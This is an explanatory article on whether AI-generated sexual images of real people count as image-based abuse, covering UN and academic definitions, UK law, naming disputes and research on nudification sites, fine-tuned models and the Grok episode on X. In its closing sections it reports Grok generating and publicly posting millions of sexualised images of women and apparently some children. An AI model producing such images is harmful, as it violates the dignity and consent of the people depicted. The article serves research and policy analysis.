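# Image-based abuse and AI-generated sexual images: does the category cover them?

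## What is image-based abuse, and which other forms of violence is it listed with?

Image-based abuse is the use of pictures or videos to threaten, harass, objectify or otherwise harm a person. Researchers and UN agencies class it as a form of technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV), which covers violence against people because of their gender that digital technology helps to commit or makes worse. In familiar cases, an ex-partner posts a nude photograph, a hacker steals one from a cloud account, or a stranger hides a camera in a changing room. Software can now also make a convincing sexual image of a real person without a camera.

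*Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Dunn, 2020), an overview for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes how somebody made a sexual deepfake of Rana Ayyub, a journalist in India, as part of an online harassment campaign. A deepfake of this kind is a video in which AI puts one person's face on another person's body. The harassment grew so severe that the United Nations called on the Indian government to protect her better. The scene in the video never happened to her, which raises the question of whether this is the same abuse as leaking a real photograph.

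One argument against counting AI-generated sexual images as image-based abuse is that a leak exposes something true and private, while a fabrication exposes nothing and misrepresents someone. On the other side, the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, whom Dunn quotes, acknowledges that deepfake sex videos do not show the person's actual body, but argues that they still "hijack people's sexual and intimate identities" and put a person's sexuality on display without consent. Whether one category can cover both depends on whether it requires a real photograph.

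### How the pictures are made

An image generator is an AI model, or a service built on one, that makes or edits pictures. Developers train the model on very large numbers of images, usually with captions, so it learns which visual patterns go with which words. Many generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the user's request, until a picture remains.

A user can generate an image from a text prompt alone. The result resembles a particular real person only if the model learned that person's appearance in training, which is more likely for famous people, or if somebody trained it further on photographs of them. A user can also supply a real photograph and have the model change part of it. Nudification does this to a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear undressed. The face and pose come from the original, but the body is made up, since the software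 has no information about what the clothes cover. A face swap replaces the face in existing footage of somebody else, so it uses two real people, the person whose face is added and the performer whose body stays on screen.

Image-based abuse predates AI. In Australia, Noelle Martin discovered that people had taken her picture from her social media profile and pasted it by hand onto pornographic images. The abuse went on for years, and people later used AI to make sexual deepfakes of her. Dunn's account of fabricated images covers pasted faces, face swaps and nudification, but she wrote it before text-prompt generators reached the general public.

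Sexual images of children are a separate legal category, child sexual abuse material, with its own offences. Dunn excludes them, and "image-based abuse" here refers to images of adults.

### What counts as technology-facilitated gender-based violence

The UN Population Fund (UNFPA), the UN's agency for sexual and reproductive health, defined TFGBV in a 2021 report, *Making All Spaces Safe*. Mikkelson, Springer and Piay-Fernandez, in *An Infographic Guide to Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, a UNFPA booklet for training and campaigns, repeat the definition word for word. It has four elements:

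- there is an act of violence;
- one or more individuals commit it;
- information and communication technologies or digital media help to commit, assist, aggravate or amplify it, "in part or fully";
- it targets a person "on the basis of their gender".

A deepfake like the one of Ayyub easily meets the technology element, since software produced the harmful material. The term "violence" is also broad enough to cover it. Mikkelson and colleagues list distress, depression, post-traumatic stress and withdrawal from public life among the effects of TFGBV, and none of these requires physical contact.

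Gender is the element that needs evidence, and there is a good deal of evidence that sexual deepfakes are gendered. Dunn reports that the company Sensity counted nearly 15,000 publicly available deepfakes, 96 percent of which were sexual deepfakes of women. She also describes a nudification tool that worked only on photographs of women. The Sensity figure covers only videos that anyone could find, so it doesn't measure pictures that people kept or shared privately. It also describes a pattern rather than any one person's motive. Someone who nudifies a colleague's photograph may say that he did it out of attraction and that her gender was beside the point, and his claim is at least arguable under the UNFPA wording.

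UN Women (2025) notes in its strategy on the subject that no internationally agreed definition exists, and adopts one that an expert meeting recommended in 2022. This definition covers acts against women because they are women, and also acts that "affect women disproportionately", whatever their motive. It also requires that the act cause or be likely to cause physical, sexual, psychological, social, political or economic harm, or infringe rights and freedoms in some other way. It protects women and girls, while UNFPA's broader wording refers to "a person".

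### Where image-based abuse sits on the UNFPA list

Mikkelson and colleagues define eight forms of TFGBV. The two most relevant here are image-based abuse, the use of images "to coerce, threaten, harass, objectify or abuse", and cyberstalking, the use of technology to monitor and stalk someone's activities, live or after the fact. The other six are online harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's personal information), technology-facilitated sexual abuse, recruitment or luring, hacking and hate speech. The list is not exhaustive. UNFPA had identified more than 40 forms by 2021, and a later study that surveyed experts in several rounds found hundreds of terms.

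Cyberstalking and image-based abuse are separate entries, and neither is a subcategory of the other. An abusive man who tracks his partner's location through her phone is stalking her without using images, while a stranger who posts one stolen nude has committed image-based abuse even if he never monitors anyone. The *Definitional Annex* from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and online hate, reprints the longer UNFPA definition of cyberstalking, which includes a motive of control or destruction and requires that the survivor feel fear. The entry for image-based abuse includes nothing comparable.

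Revenge pornography, the popular name for an ex-partner's sharing of sexual images without consent, is one form of image-based abuse. Dunn advises against the phrase because "revenge" suggests that the person in the picture deserved it and "pornography" suggests that strangers may legitimately enjoy it. The phrase is also inaccurate in many cases. Hunter Moore, an American who ran a website of other people's sexual images in the early 2010s, was after profit. The hackers who copied celebrities' private photographs in 2014 were not their ex-partners. The motives Dunn collects from earlier research include status, money, bonding with other men and sexual gratification. The phrase is even less accurate for generated images, which can be made without a relationship, a grudge or an original picture.

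The UNFPA wording defines image-based abuse by what somebody does with an image. It does not mention how the image was made, sex or consent. Mikkelson and colleagues introduce sex and consent in the sentence that follows, where they name deepfakes as a form of image-based abuse. They describe deepfakes as "non-consensual sexual imagery created using AI tools".

This list therefore explicitly includes AI-generated sexual images, though rather loosely. Mikkelson and colleagues give no reason for the inclusion, and they use "deepfake" for any AI-made sexual image without consent, although the word more often means any realistic fake, including one of a politician's speech. A few pages later, their longer list of 40-odd forms has separate entries for "Deepfakes", "Synthetic sexual media" and "Image-based abuse". That list is alphabetical and has no hierarchy, so this is not quite a contradiction,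 but a reader who saw only that page would take them for different things.

### Four ways of classifying the same act

The lists are untidy partly because they mix different ways of classifying violence. Mikkelson and colleagues describe four ways to classify technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which are by the perpetrator's behaviour (such as cyberstalking), the tactic (image-based abuse), the relationship between survivor and perpetrator (intimate partner violence through technology) and the tool (AI-generated abuse).

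If a man tracks his former wife's accounts for months, uses an image generator to make a nude picture of her, and sends it to her employer, four labels apply at once. The abuse is cyberstalking because of his behaviour, image-based abuse because of the tactic, intimate partner violence because of the relationship, and AI-generated abuse because of the technology.

In this scheme, "AI-generated" describes the tool and "image-based" describes the tactic, so calling generated pictures "AI abuse" doesn't exclude them from image-based abuse. Using a new tool doesn't change the tactic, just as switching to digital cameras didn't. Sharing a tactic doesn't mean that the two kinds of picture do the same damage or call for the same remedy.

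Mikkelson and colleagues note that survivors often experience several forms of violence at once. Dunn gives the example of someone who creates a nude image of another person and posts it on a fake profile with that person's contact details. This combines image-based sexual abuse, disclosure of private information, impersonation and harassment.

### How other lists arrange it

One of Dunn's nine headings is image-based sexual abuse, a term she takes from the legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley. It covers six kinds of conduct, including leaks by ex-partners, hidden cameras, the filming of sexual assault, and synthetic media. ISD's 2026 annex uses five "super-types" of harm and classifies the same conduct differently.

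| Conduct | Mikkelson and colleagues (8 forms) | Dunn (9 forms) | ISD (5 super-types) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking through technology | Its own heading | Its own heading, with monitoring | Part of online harassment |
| An ex-partner's leak of a nude photograph | Image-based abuse | Image-based sexual abuse | Intimate image abuse |
| Blackmail with a sexual image | Image-based abuse, since the wording includes coercion | Image-based sexual abuse | Its own heading, sexual extortion |
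| An AI-made sexual image of a real person | Image-based abuse | Image-based sexual abuse | Intimate image abuse, as "deceptive synthetic media" |

The three lists treat stalking and blackmail differently, but all of them group leaked photographs with AI-generated ones. This is decent evidence that people who build these lists regard the two as the same kind of act. The evidence would be stronger if the lists were independent, but ISD compiles its glossary from other organisations' definitions, including those of UNFPA and CIGI. ISD also lists "deepfake impersonation" as a variant of online impersonation, so a fabricated video can fall under that category too.

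ISD lists several organisations' definitions of image abuse, which differ on what the perpetrator has to do. The European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency, includes manipulated images but defines the abuse as distributing them or threatening to. Chayn and End Cyber Abuse, two groups that work against online abuse, include "taking, creating, altering, or sharing". Someone who generates a sexual picture of a colleague and neither shares it nor threatens to has therefore committed image-based abuse under the Chayn definition but not under the European one. This difference matters much more for generated pictures than for leaked photographs, which have by definition been distributed.

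### Counting it

Estimates of the prevalence of technology-facilitated violence against women are hard to compare because there is no agreed definition. UN Women cites a global assessment that put it between 16 and 58 per cent, and Mikkelson and colleagues cite a study of 18 countries that found 59.9 per cent. The estimates differ partly because the studies covered different countries and samples, and probably also because they counted different acts.

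The UN Statistical Commission, through which national statistics offices agree on common standards, has asked UN Women, the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNFPA to propose a framework for internationally comparable figures. The framework is unfinished, and a September 2025 roadmap in the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Gender Statistics' *Technology-facilitated Violence Against Women* (2025) sets out nine steps running to 2028. The first is to collect existing survey methods, and later steps include a draft, a global consultation, a pilot and, finally, endorsement. The concept note for a March 2026 meeting, the UN Statistical Commission's *Progress towards a statistical framework for measuring technology-facilitated violence against women* (2026), still listed the framework's components and indicators as questions for discussion. The note also names "non-consensual image-based abuse"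 and "deepfake videos" as separate new forms of violence. UNFPA's list of 40-odd forms separates them too, but its list of eight, like Dunn's and ISD's lists, puts sexual deepfakes under image abuse.

WHO is revising the questionnaire for its multi-country study of violence against women. Its slides in SVRI's *Measuring TFGBV* (2026), from an April panel of the Sexual Violence Research Initiative, treat technology as a mode of the violence that the survey already measures. They place a question about a partner who tracks a woman by GPS under controlling behaviour, and a question about someone sharing sexual photos or videos "of you" without consent under sexual violence and harassment by people other than partners. None of the sample questions mentions fabricated pictures. A woman whose face somebody put on a stranger's body could reasonably answer yes or no to the question about photos "of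 you", so a survey with that wording would count some of these cases and miss others, with no way to tell how many.

WHO's *New brief highlights gaps and recommendations for improving violence data on women* (2026), published in September, calls for further work on measuring technology-facilitated sexual violence. Its examples are the sharing of nude images without consent and rape threats online.

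## Did the category include fabricated images before image generators existed?

Yes, Dunn took the term "image-based sexual abuse" from McGlynn and Rackley, whose definition already covered faked pictures. McGlynn and Rackley (2017), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, define the term as the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private sexual images", and explain in a footnote that "creation" includes digital manipulation. The fakes they knew of were made with photo-editing software. The term "deepfake porn" emerged only in 2017, according to Rigotti, McGlynn and Benning (2024), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse and EU Law*, and text-prompt generators reached the public later.

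The 2017 article covers fakes only in a paragraph, the footnote and a recommendation about criminal law, though. Most of its argument concerns photographs of real events, so it remains open whether the definition and the reasons behind it also fit fabricated images.

### The case against "revenge porn"

McGlynn and Rackley share Dunn's objections to the term "revenge porn", but they are more worried about its effect on legislation. In 2015 Parliament made it an offence in England and Wales to disclose private sexual photographs with intent to distress the person shown. That fits a vengeful ex-boyfriend, but not a man who sells the pictures, passes them round to amuse his friends, or hopes that the woman shown never finds out. The word "porn" also led some legislators to think that the picture had to be pornographic or that the perpetrator had to be seeking sexual gratification.

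Older law had the same problem. Lawmakers wrote England's voyeurism offence with the "peeping tom" in mind, so it required a sexual motive and a victim who was doing something private. At the time, it often did not cover a man who photographed up a woman's skirt on a train, because travelling by train is not a private act.

Each law covered a familiar case but not the next one that arose. McGlynn and Rackley wanted one concept that would let lawmakers consider all these acts together. The phrase first appeared in an Australian news report in October 2015, and they defined it and took it to the Scottish Parliament's Justice Committee the following month.

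### What the words of the definition mean

The word "creation" brings fakes into the category. McGlynn and Rackley define it as "the making of any image", in hard copy or any other medium, "by any means, including digital manipulation". That wording is broad enough to cover software that did not yet exist. However, the same footnote defines an image as a photograph or film, and a picture generated from a text prompt is neither in the ordinary sense. This looks like a drafting accident, because their reason for including fakes is the harm to the person shown, which doesn't depend on a camera.

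The "and/or" also means that creating a picture is abusive in itself, whether or not anyone shares it. McGlynn and Rackley therefore agree with Chayn, and disagree with the European Institute for Gender Equality, about the colleague who generates a nude and keeps it to himself. "Distribution" covers the person who first posts a picture, everyone who forwards it and the sites that host it, though McGlynn and Rackley don't hold them all equally culpable.

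They count an image as "sexual" if somebody could use it to exploit the depicted person's sexual identity and harm her sexual dignity and autonomy, and they avoid listing body parts or acts. A photograph of feet doesn't qualify, even if someone uses it for sexual purposes, because feet are not part of most people's sexual identity. This test doesn't depend on whether the scene took place.

Consent works much the same way for fakes as for photographs. People can limit what they agree to, so a woman who sends her partner a nude has not agreed to his friends seeing it. By the same reasoning, a woman who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to a stranger using software to make her look naked in it.

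"Private" is the awkward word. For McGlynn and Rackley it depends on the choices of the person shown:

- A nude that a model posed for in a pornographic magazine is sexual but not private.
- A naked selfie for one partner is both.
- An upskirt photograph is private even if the man took it on a bus, since the woman never chose to expose herself.
- A picture of a streaker at a match is not private, because the streaker chose to let anyone look.

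They suggest presuming that every sexual image is private until the person in it agrees to publication.

These examples all concern who was allowed to see something real, and a fake shows nothing real. The presumption still applies, because the depicted person never agreed to publication, but "private" can no longer mean something she had kept hidden. McGlynn and Rackley addressed this problem in a second article, which also supplied the theory behind the category.

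### The continuum argument

McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton (2017), in *Beyond 'Revenge Porn'*, borrow their theory from the feminist researcher Liz Kelly, who described sexual violence as a continuum in a 1988 book. Kelly used "continuum" in two senses. In the first, events shade into each other without sharp lines between them. In the second, acts that look different share a basic common character, which in sexual violence is the abuse, intimidation, coercion, intrusion, threat and force that men use to control women. She wanted to challenge the ranking of sexual offences.

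McGlynn and colleagues apply this idea to images in two steps. They argue that leaks, hidden cameras, upskirting, sexual extortion, recordings of rape and faked pictures form a continuum with one another. They then argue that all of these sit on the larger continuum of sexual violence, alongside physical assault. They find five characteristics that the image practices have in common:

- the images are sexual;
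- the perpetrators are mostly men and the victims mostly women;
- the harassment and abuse are sexualised;
- the harms are breaches of the rights to dignity, sexual autonomy and sexual expression;
- public debate, law and policy play the abuse down.

None of the five characteristics mentions a camera, a real event or a secret. A pornographic image with someone's face pasted onto it clearly has the first, and the evidence on who makes deepfakes of whom supports the second. Whether fakes violate the rights in the fourth needs more argument. McGlynn and Rackley's account of dignity applies well to fakes, because they hold that failing to respect someone as an equal violates her dignity even if she suffers no distress or financial loss. Their account of privacy applies less well. When an ex-partner leaks a photograph, the wrong is that he broke the trust in which she shared it, but a woman has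 shared nothing in confidence with a stranger who makes a fake from her public profile picture.

The fifth characteristic is odd because it describes how other people react rather than what the perpetrator does. Secret filming would still be image-based sexual abuse if every parliament began to take it seriously. The characteristic also makes the theory rather hard to argue with, since anyone who thinks fakes are less serious counts as another example of someone playing them down.

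McGlynn and colleagues present the concept's breadth as an advantage, calling it "future-proof" and expecting it to cover kinds of abuse that nobody had yet imagined. The concept needed no amendment to cover fabricated images when deepfakes arrived. But a continuum is better at showing that a new act resembles the old ones than at showing where the category stops. Its proponents disagree, for example, about cyberflashing, the sending of genital pictures to someone who did not ask for them. Rackley told HuffPost UK that the term would cover both cyberflashing and deepfake pornography. Rigotti and colleagues say that cyberflashing does not strictly fall within the definition, although researchers increasingly treat it as an instance.

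### How an edit turns a public photograph into a private image

Both 2017 articles use the term "sexualised photoshopping" for combining a person's head or another part of her body with a pornographic image so that she seems to be taking part. McGlynn and colleagues note that viewers often could not spot the edit even then, and that websites were already offering to produce such pictures. They cite an estimate by Charlotte Laws, an American campaigner, that about 12 percent of non-consensual pornography had been photoshopped or otherwise manipulated. The figure is rough and comes from her own investigation, which she discussed on the radio in 2013, but it suggests that fakes were an ordinary part of the problem before AI made them easy to produce.

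Their answer to the puzzle about "private" is again in a footnote. They argue that even a public photograph becomes private once somebody has edited it in this way, because the person in it has lost the "freedom to choose the portrayal of their sexual self". The edited picture shows no real scene, its source was open to everyone, and the editor may have posted it on a public website, so the argument makes sense only if "private" now refers to the person's right to decide how they are portrayed rather than to secrecy.

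This is a defensible change in the meaning of "private". It explains why a nudified profile picture wrongs someone whose body nobody has seen, and it is close to Citron's argument that deepfakes hijack a person's sexual identity. But it also means that "private" excludes less than it was supposed to. If the wrong lies in portraying somebody sexually without her agreement, almost any sexual picture of an unwilling person is private, perhaps including an obvious drawing.

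### The Ministry of Justice's objection

The UK government did not accept that fabricated images belonged in the same category as leaked ones. In August 2016 Sir Oliver Heald, then a justice minister, wrote to McGlynn in reply to a request to extend the law to manipulated images. McGlynn and colleagues quote the unpublished letter, in which Heald conceded that manipulated images were "still distressing" but denied that they could do as much damage as leaked pictures of real sexual events.

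The 2015 offence also covered only private sexual images that recorded something real. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, an image did not count if it was private and sexual only because somebody had altered it or combined it with something else. The notes give the examples of a non-sexual photograph edited to make it sexual and a person's photograph merged with a sexual picture of someone else. A genuine private nude could still count after retouching. Scotland, by contrast, included digitally altered images in 2016. England and Wales have since replaced the 2015 offence, and the College of Policing describes a new offence of threatening to share a picture that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state.

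McGlynn and colleagues reply that victims' experience suggests otherwise. They write that people whose pictures have been faked suffer a breach of trust, a loss of dignity, harassment and abuse, and that it matters little to them whether the picture was originally sexual. They cite press reports of individual cases and a statement from an Australian women's organisation that an altered image can do as much harm as an unaltered one once it spreads.

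These cases show that fakes cause serious harm, but the minister's claim was about degree, and a few cases cannot show that fakes do as much damage as leaks on average. Heald offers no evidence for his claim either, at least in the quoted passage. He might be right, since a person can truthfully deny a fake but not a recording. But a denial helps only if people believe it, and it makes no difference to strangers who don't care whether the picture is real. Direct comparisons of how people judge the two came later.

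The disagreement matters less to the definition than either side implies, because the category already contains acts of very different severity, from an upskirt photograph to a video of a rape. If Heald was right about the degree of harm, that is a reason for a lower sentence, not for putting the act in a different category, unless image-based sexual abuse is wrong because it records a real event. McGlynn and Rackley's account of dignity and consent does not support that view.

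The government also argued that image-based sexual abuse was not a form of sexual offending, because the offence required no sexual contact, intent or gratification. McGlynn and colleagues have the stronger argument. English law already treated indecent exposure and coercing somebody to watch a sexual act as sexual offences, and neither involves contact. This matters even more for fakes than for leaks, because someone who fakes a picture may never have met the person in it.

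### How later definitions differ

Later writers kept the term but changed what it covers. In 2018 the Australian researcher Anastasia Powell and colleagues divided image-based sexual abuse into five types: retribution in a relationship, sexual extortion, voyeurism, commercial exploitation and the recording of sexual assaults. Ablett (2024) reproduces the list in *A Feminist Exploration of Image-Based Sexual Abuse*. None of the five types is fabrication, although a blackmailer could use a fake image.

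A year later, a report included fakes again. *Shattering Lives and Myths* (2019), by McGlynn, Rackley and Johnson, covers the UK part of a research project on image-based sexual abuse in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, which Nicola Henry led with Powell, Asher Flynn, McGlynn, Rackley and others. The report defines the abuse twice. The summary's definition covers taking or distributing nude or sexual images without consent, or threatening to, and lists "fakeporn" as an example. The fuller definition on the next page covers "taking or creating" images, expressly including "fake" nudes, and also covers threats to create an image.

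The difference between the two wordings matters because "taking" implies a camera. For photographs, a definition that lists taking, sharing and threatening covers everyone, including a man who films secretly and keeps the film, but for generated images it misses a man who makes a picture and keeps it.

Hall, Hearn and Lewis (2023), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, leave the same gap for a different reason. Their definition covers "real or fake" images but only the sharing of them. Ablett's doctoral thesis defines the abuse as taking, sharing and threatening to share images, and classes the creation of deepfake pornography separately, as a form of technology-facilitated sexual violence. Rigotti and colleagues give the fullest academic definition, which covers creating, taking, sharing and threats, and explicitly includes "altered or manipulated media".

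The widest definition comes from an American campaign group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. In *Identifying Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, Thompson, McNamara and colleagues (2024) include the creation, manipulation, theft or "any use" of images for sexual purposes without meaningful consent. They also include attacks on a person's avatar in virtual reality, and AI pornography that shows no identifiable person, on the grounds that developers trained the models on pictures of real people who had not agreed to it. Including pornography of no identifiable person departs from the original idea, since every other definition here protects a person whom the image shows or appears to show.

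| Definition | Acts it covers | Fabricated images |
|---|---|---|
| McGlynn and Rackley, 2017 | Creating, distributing | Included, in a footnote and an example |
| McGlynn and colleagues, 2019 summary | Taking, distributing, threatening | Named as an example |
| McGlynn and colleagues, 2019 full version | Taking, creating, sharing, threatening | Included by name |
| Hall and colleagues, 2023 | Sharing | Included by name |
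| Ablett, 2024 | Taking, sharing, threatening to share | Not mentioned |
| Rigotti and colleagues, 2024 | Creating, taking, sharing, threatening to distribute | Included by name |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2024 | Creating, manipulating, stealing, extorting, distributing, threatening, any sexual use | Included by name |

Most of these writers agree that the category can include fake images, but they disagree about whether making one is enough to count as abuse. The 2017 definition was clearer on this than several later ones.

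### The dispute over names

Researchers have largely abandoned "revenge porn". Sophie Maddocks, who studies the subject at the University of Pennsylvania, told The 19th (2024) that many of them began to settle on "image-based sexual abuse" about ten years earlier. They disagree about whether any name containing "pornography" is acceptable. Some American legal scholars, including Citron, prefer "non-consensual pornography", which at least drops the reference to motive. McGlynn and colleagues object that readers may take it for a genre of pornography about non-consent, and that it may imply that all other pornography is consensual. Ablett adds that the term emphasizes the product and, as writers use it, distribution, so it leaves out the act of taking the picture.

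This rule is hard to keep for fakes. McGlynn and colleagues reject "revenge porn" in their 2019 report but use "fakeporn" throughout, and Rigotti and colleagues write "deepfake porn", though in quotation marks. "Porn" is more accurate for fakes than for leaked images, because someone who pastes a face into a pornographic film starts with pornography, whereas a couple's private video was never meant as pornography. But the word still describes the image from the viewer's point of view.

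McGlynn and Rackley rejected the word "intimate" in 2017 because it can cover pictures that are private but not sexual. The Scottish government's example was a photograph of a Muslim woman without her usual headscarf. McGlynn and Rackley accepted that spreading such a picture could be just as distressing, but they wanted a term for specifically sexual harm. By 2024 McGlynn was using "intimate" in a definition she wrote with Rigotti and Benning, who criticise existing laws for overlooking the experiences of minority groups. European law, at least, seems to have adopted the broader word.

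Thompson and colleagues reject "nonconsensual intimate imagery" for nearly the opposite reason. In their view, intimacy means closeness between people, so the word makes exploitation and blackmail sound pleasant. They add that many of the pictures people feed into nudification software were never intimate, because they show clothed people doing nothing sexual. This confuses the source picture with the result. The term describes the picture the software produces, and a realistic nude of a named woman is intimate in the sense that matters, whatever picture it was made from. Thompson and colleagues use "forged pornography" instead, but "pornography" is also a disputed word.

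Powell and Henry used the term "image-based sexual exploitation", by analogy with the law on child exploitation material, and a representative of Dublin Women's Aid proposed "image-based sexual violence". McGlynn and colleagues thought that "abuse" better conveyed what victims describe, and that "violence" would make many people think of physical force.

Ablett's proposal would instead move cases out of the category. She surveyed and interviewed people in the UK about images taken or shared without their consent and found two patterns. In the first, the abuse usually grew out of an intimate relationship or had a sexual or controlling motive, and women were more often the victims. In the second, friends or groups of people photographed someone partly undressed, usually a man, apparently as a joke, as bullying or to bond with each other. She keeps "image-based sexual abuse" for the first pattern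 and calls the second "image-based abuse". She argues that combining them confuses both prevention and support, but acknowledges that her evidence on the second pattern is limited.

UNFPA uses "image-based abuse" as the umbrella term, whereas Ablett uses it for what remains after she has taken out the sexual cases. She differs more deeply from McGlynn and Rackley, because she separates sexual from non-sexual abuse partly by the perpetrator's motive. They kept motive out of their definition because the label "revenge porn" had produced law that depends on it. If a group of students nudify a classmate's photograph for a laugh, McGlynn and Rackley would call it image-based sexual abuse because of the picture. Ablett's test could make it ordinary bullying with an image, even though the picture is as sexual as any leaked nude.

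## How do image generators change the making and spread of these images?

When McGlynn and Rackley included "by any means" in their 2017 definition, making a convincing fake still took some skill. Over the next eight years, software came to do most of that work, and later some of the publishing.

### From face swaps to nudification sites

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history in December 2017, when users of a Reddit forum made dozens of nude pictures of famous women with a face-swap model. Reddit banned the forum two months later, and many of its roughly 90,000 subscribers moved to a dedicated website, MrDeepFakes. Face-swap software was hard to use, so a fairly small number of skilled people made the videos, mostly of female celebrities. At its peak in 2023, MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos of about 3,800 people (Conger,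 Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026).

Using a nudification service takes no skill beyond uploading a photograph. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, studied 20 such websites in July 2024. They collected names from campaign groups and "top apps" articles until they found no new ones, which gave them 24 sites, four of which had since gone offline. They went through each of the remaining 20 as a customer would and recorded every screen. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to these companies, so their findings describe what the sites advertise.

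Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Nine offered to show the person in a sexual act. Ten required the depicted person's consent in their terms of service, and seven of those repeated this requirement during age checks or before generating the image. None tried to verify consent.

All 20 sites were businesses. On the cheapest paid plans, an automated image cost 31 cents on average. One site instead gave each photograph to a human "expert" working with AI tools and charged $20, about 65 times as much, which gives some idea of how far full automation lowered the price. Eight sites paid affiliates to bring in customers, and the published rates ranged from 25 to 50 percent of the revenue. Five sold access to their model so that other businesses could offer it under their own names, so there were probably fewer separate systems than sites.

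ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. Individual sites ranged from a few hundred visitors to almost 4 million. These counts don't measure how many images the sites produce, which nobody outside the companies knows.

Similar services are sold on Fiverr, an ordinary freelance marketplace. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content there, including training custom models to produce explicit images, a service researchers had not previously documented. Not all of this is abuse. More than half of the sellers aimed their work at OnlyFans, a subscription site for adult content, and some customers may want pictures of themselves or of invented characters. But 83 percent of the sellers advertised features that could also be used to make images of people who had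 not consented.

### Downloadable models of real people

Some people make the images on their own computers with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify outside the maker's control. A user can train such a model further on a small set of photographs until it reliably reproduces one person's face and body, and then share the modified version.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 of these modified models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some makers reported using as few as 20 photographs to make a model. Most of the people depicted were actors, musicians or internet personalities, but one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a second sample, the researchers checked by hand more than 15,000 models from two popular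 open-weight families on Civitai and another site. Of these, 2,083 depicted an identifiable person, and 96 percent of those depicted women.

The 35,000 models counted by Hawkins and colleagues can depict a real person, but they were not necessarily made for sexual pictures. Ding and colleagues cite the study as evidence that most of them are sexual, but it does not show that. About 14 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1 percent had "nude". The true share is probably higher than the tags suggest, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images to check. Download totals are also a poor guide to the number of pictures, since one downloaded model can produce any number of them.

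Civitai banned all models of real people in 2025. According to reporting that Ding and colleagues cite, users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another platform.

Model counts also provide little information about people who are not famous, because newer systems can make a picture of a colleague from a single photograph, without the user having to train a model. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected every archived thread over 41 days in early 2026 from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to make sexual versions. Their classifiers identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. About a third were videos, which were mostly a few seconds long and typically made from an ordinary photograph. About 56 percent of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities.

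Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7 percent in earlier studies and describe a shift from public figures to people in users' own social circles. The contrast is weaker than it looks because MrDeepFakes, the main source for earlier research, allowed only celebrities. The study's celebrity classifier also matched human labels on only 88 of 100 test images, and a non-celebrity is not necessarily someone the user knows. Still, requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by almost three to one, which is good evidence that private people are at risk wherever a site's rules allow such requests.

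### Four steps become one

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide the older way of producing these images into four steps. The person who wants the picture has to:

1. get a tool, such as a nudification site or a modified open-weight model;
2. find a photograph of the target and upload it;
3. generate the image in private;
4. distribute it somewhere else.

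Each step in making and spreading an image takes some effort, and the gap between making it and sharing it matters most. Someone who has made an image must still decide to share it, choose where, and post it from their own account.

A chatbot inside a social network removes most of the steps in making and spreading these images, because the tool and usually the photograph are already on the platform. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has been part of X (formerly Twitter) since December 2024. A user can reply to somebody's photograph, mention Grok's public account and ask for a change. Grok then posts the edited picture in the same thread, so generating the picture also publishes it.

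In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examines how people summon Grok, using 50,000 posts that mentioned it in the last week of December 2025. Of these posts, 95 percent were replies, nearly all of them under somebody else's post. In at least a quarter of the posts, users asked for an image. Bouchaud does not give separate figures for the image requests, so the proportion that concerned somebody else's photograph is unknown.

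The woman in the photograph may find the altered version under her own post, where her followers can see it. Conger and colleagues quote one woman who replied on 5 January 2026, "I didn't give you my permission". Posting it there also suits people who want to humiliate the target in public, a motive that ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found to be common among those who request such pictures.

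The older route, in which people generate a picture privately and then distribute it separately, still exists. Grok's own app and website work this way, as do nudification sites and open-weight models.

### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit any image posted on the platform with one click. Users almost immediately began requesting edits that undressed women or put them in bikinis or sexual poses. On 31 December, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* found that Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

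Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" by 3 January, according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). X restricted the feature in two stages during January, while several governments opened investigations. Oregon and Virginia sued over the episode in November, Dupré reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026).

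The best-known estimate for the episode is that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group that studies online hate. The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, and the researchers applied that share to the total. The estimate includes about 23,000 images that appear to show children.

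With a sample that large, chance alone would move the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The definition affects the estimate much more. An image counted if it showed a photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids, so a picture of a woman in an ordinary swimsuit counted.

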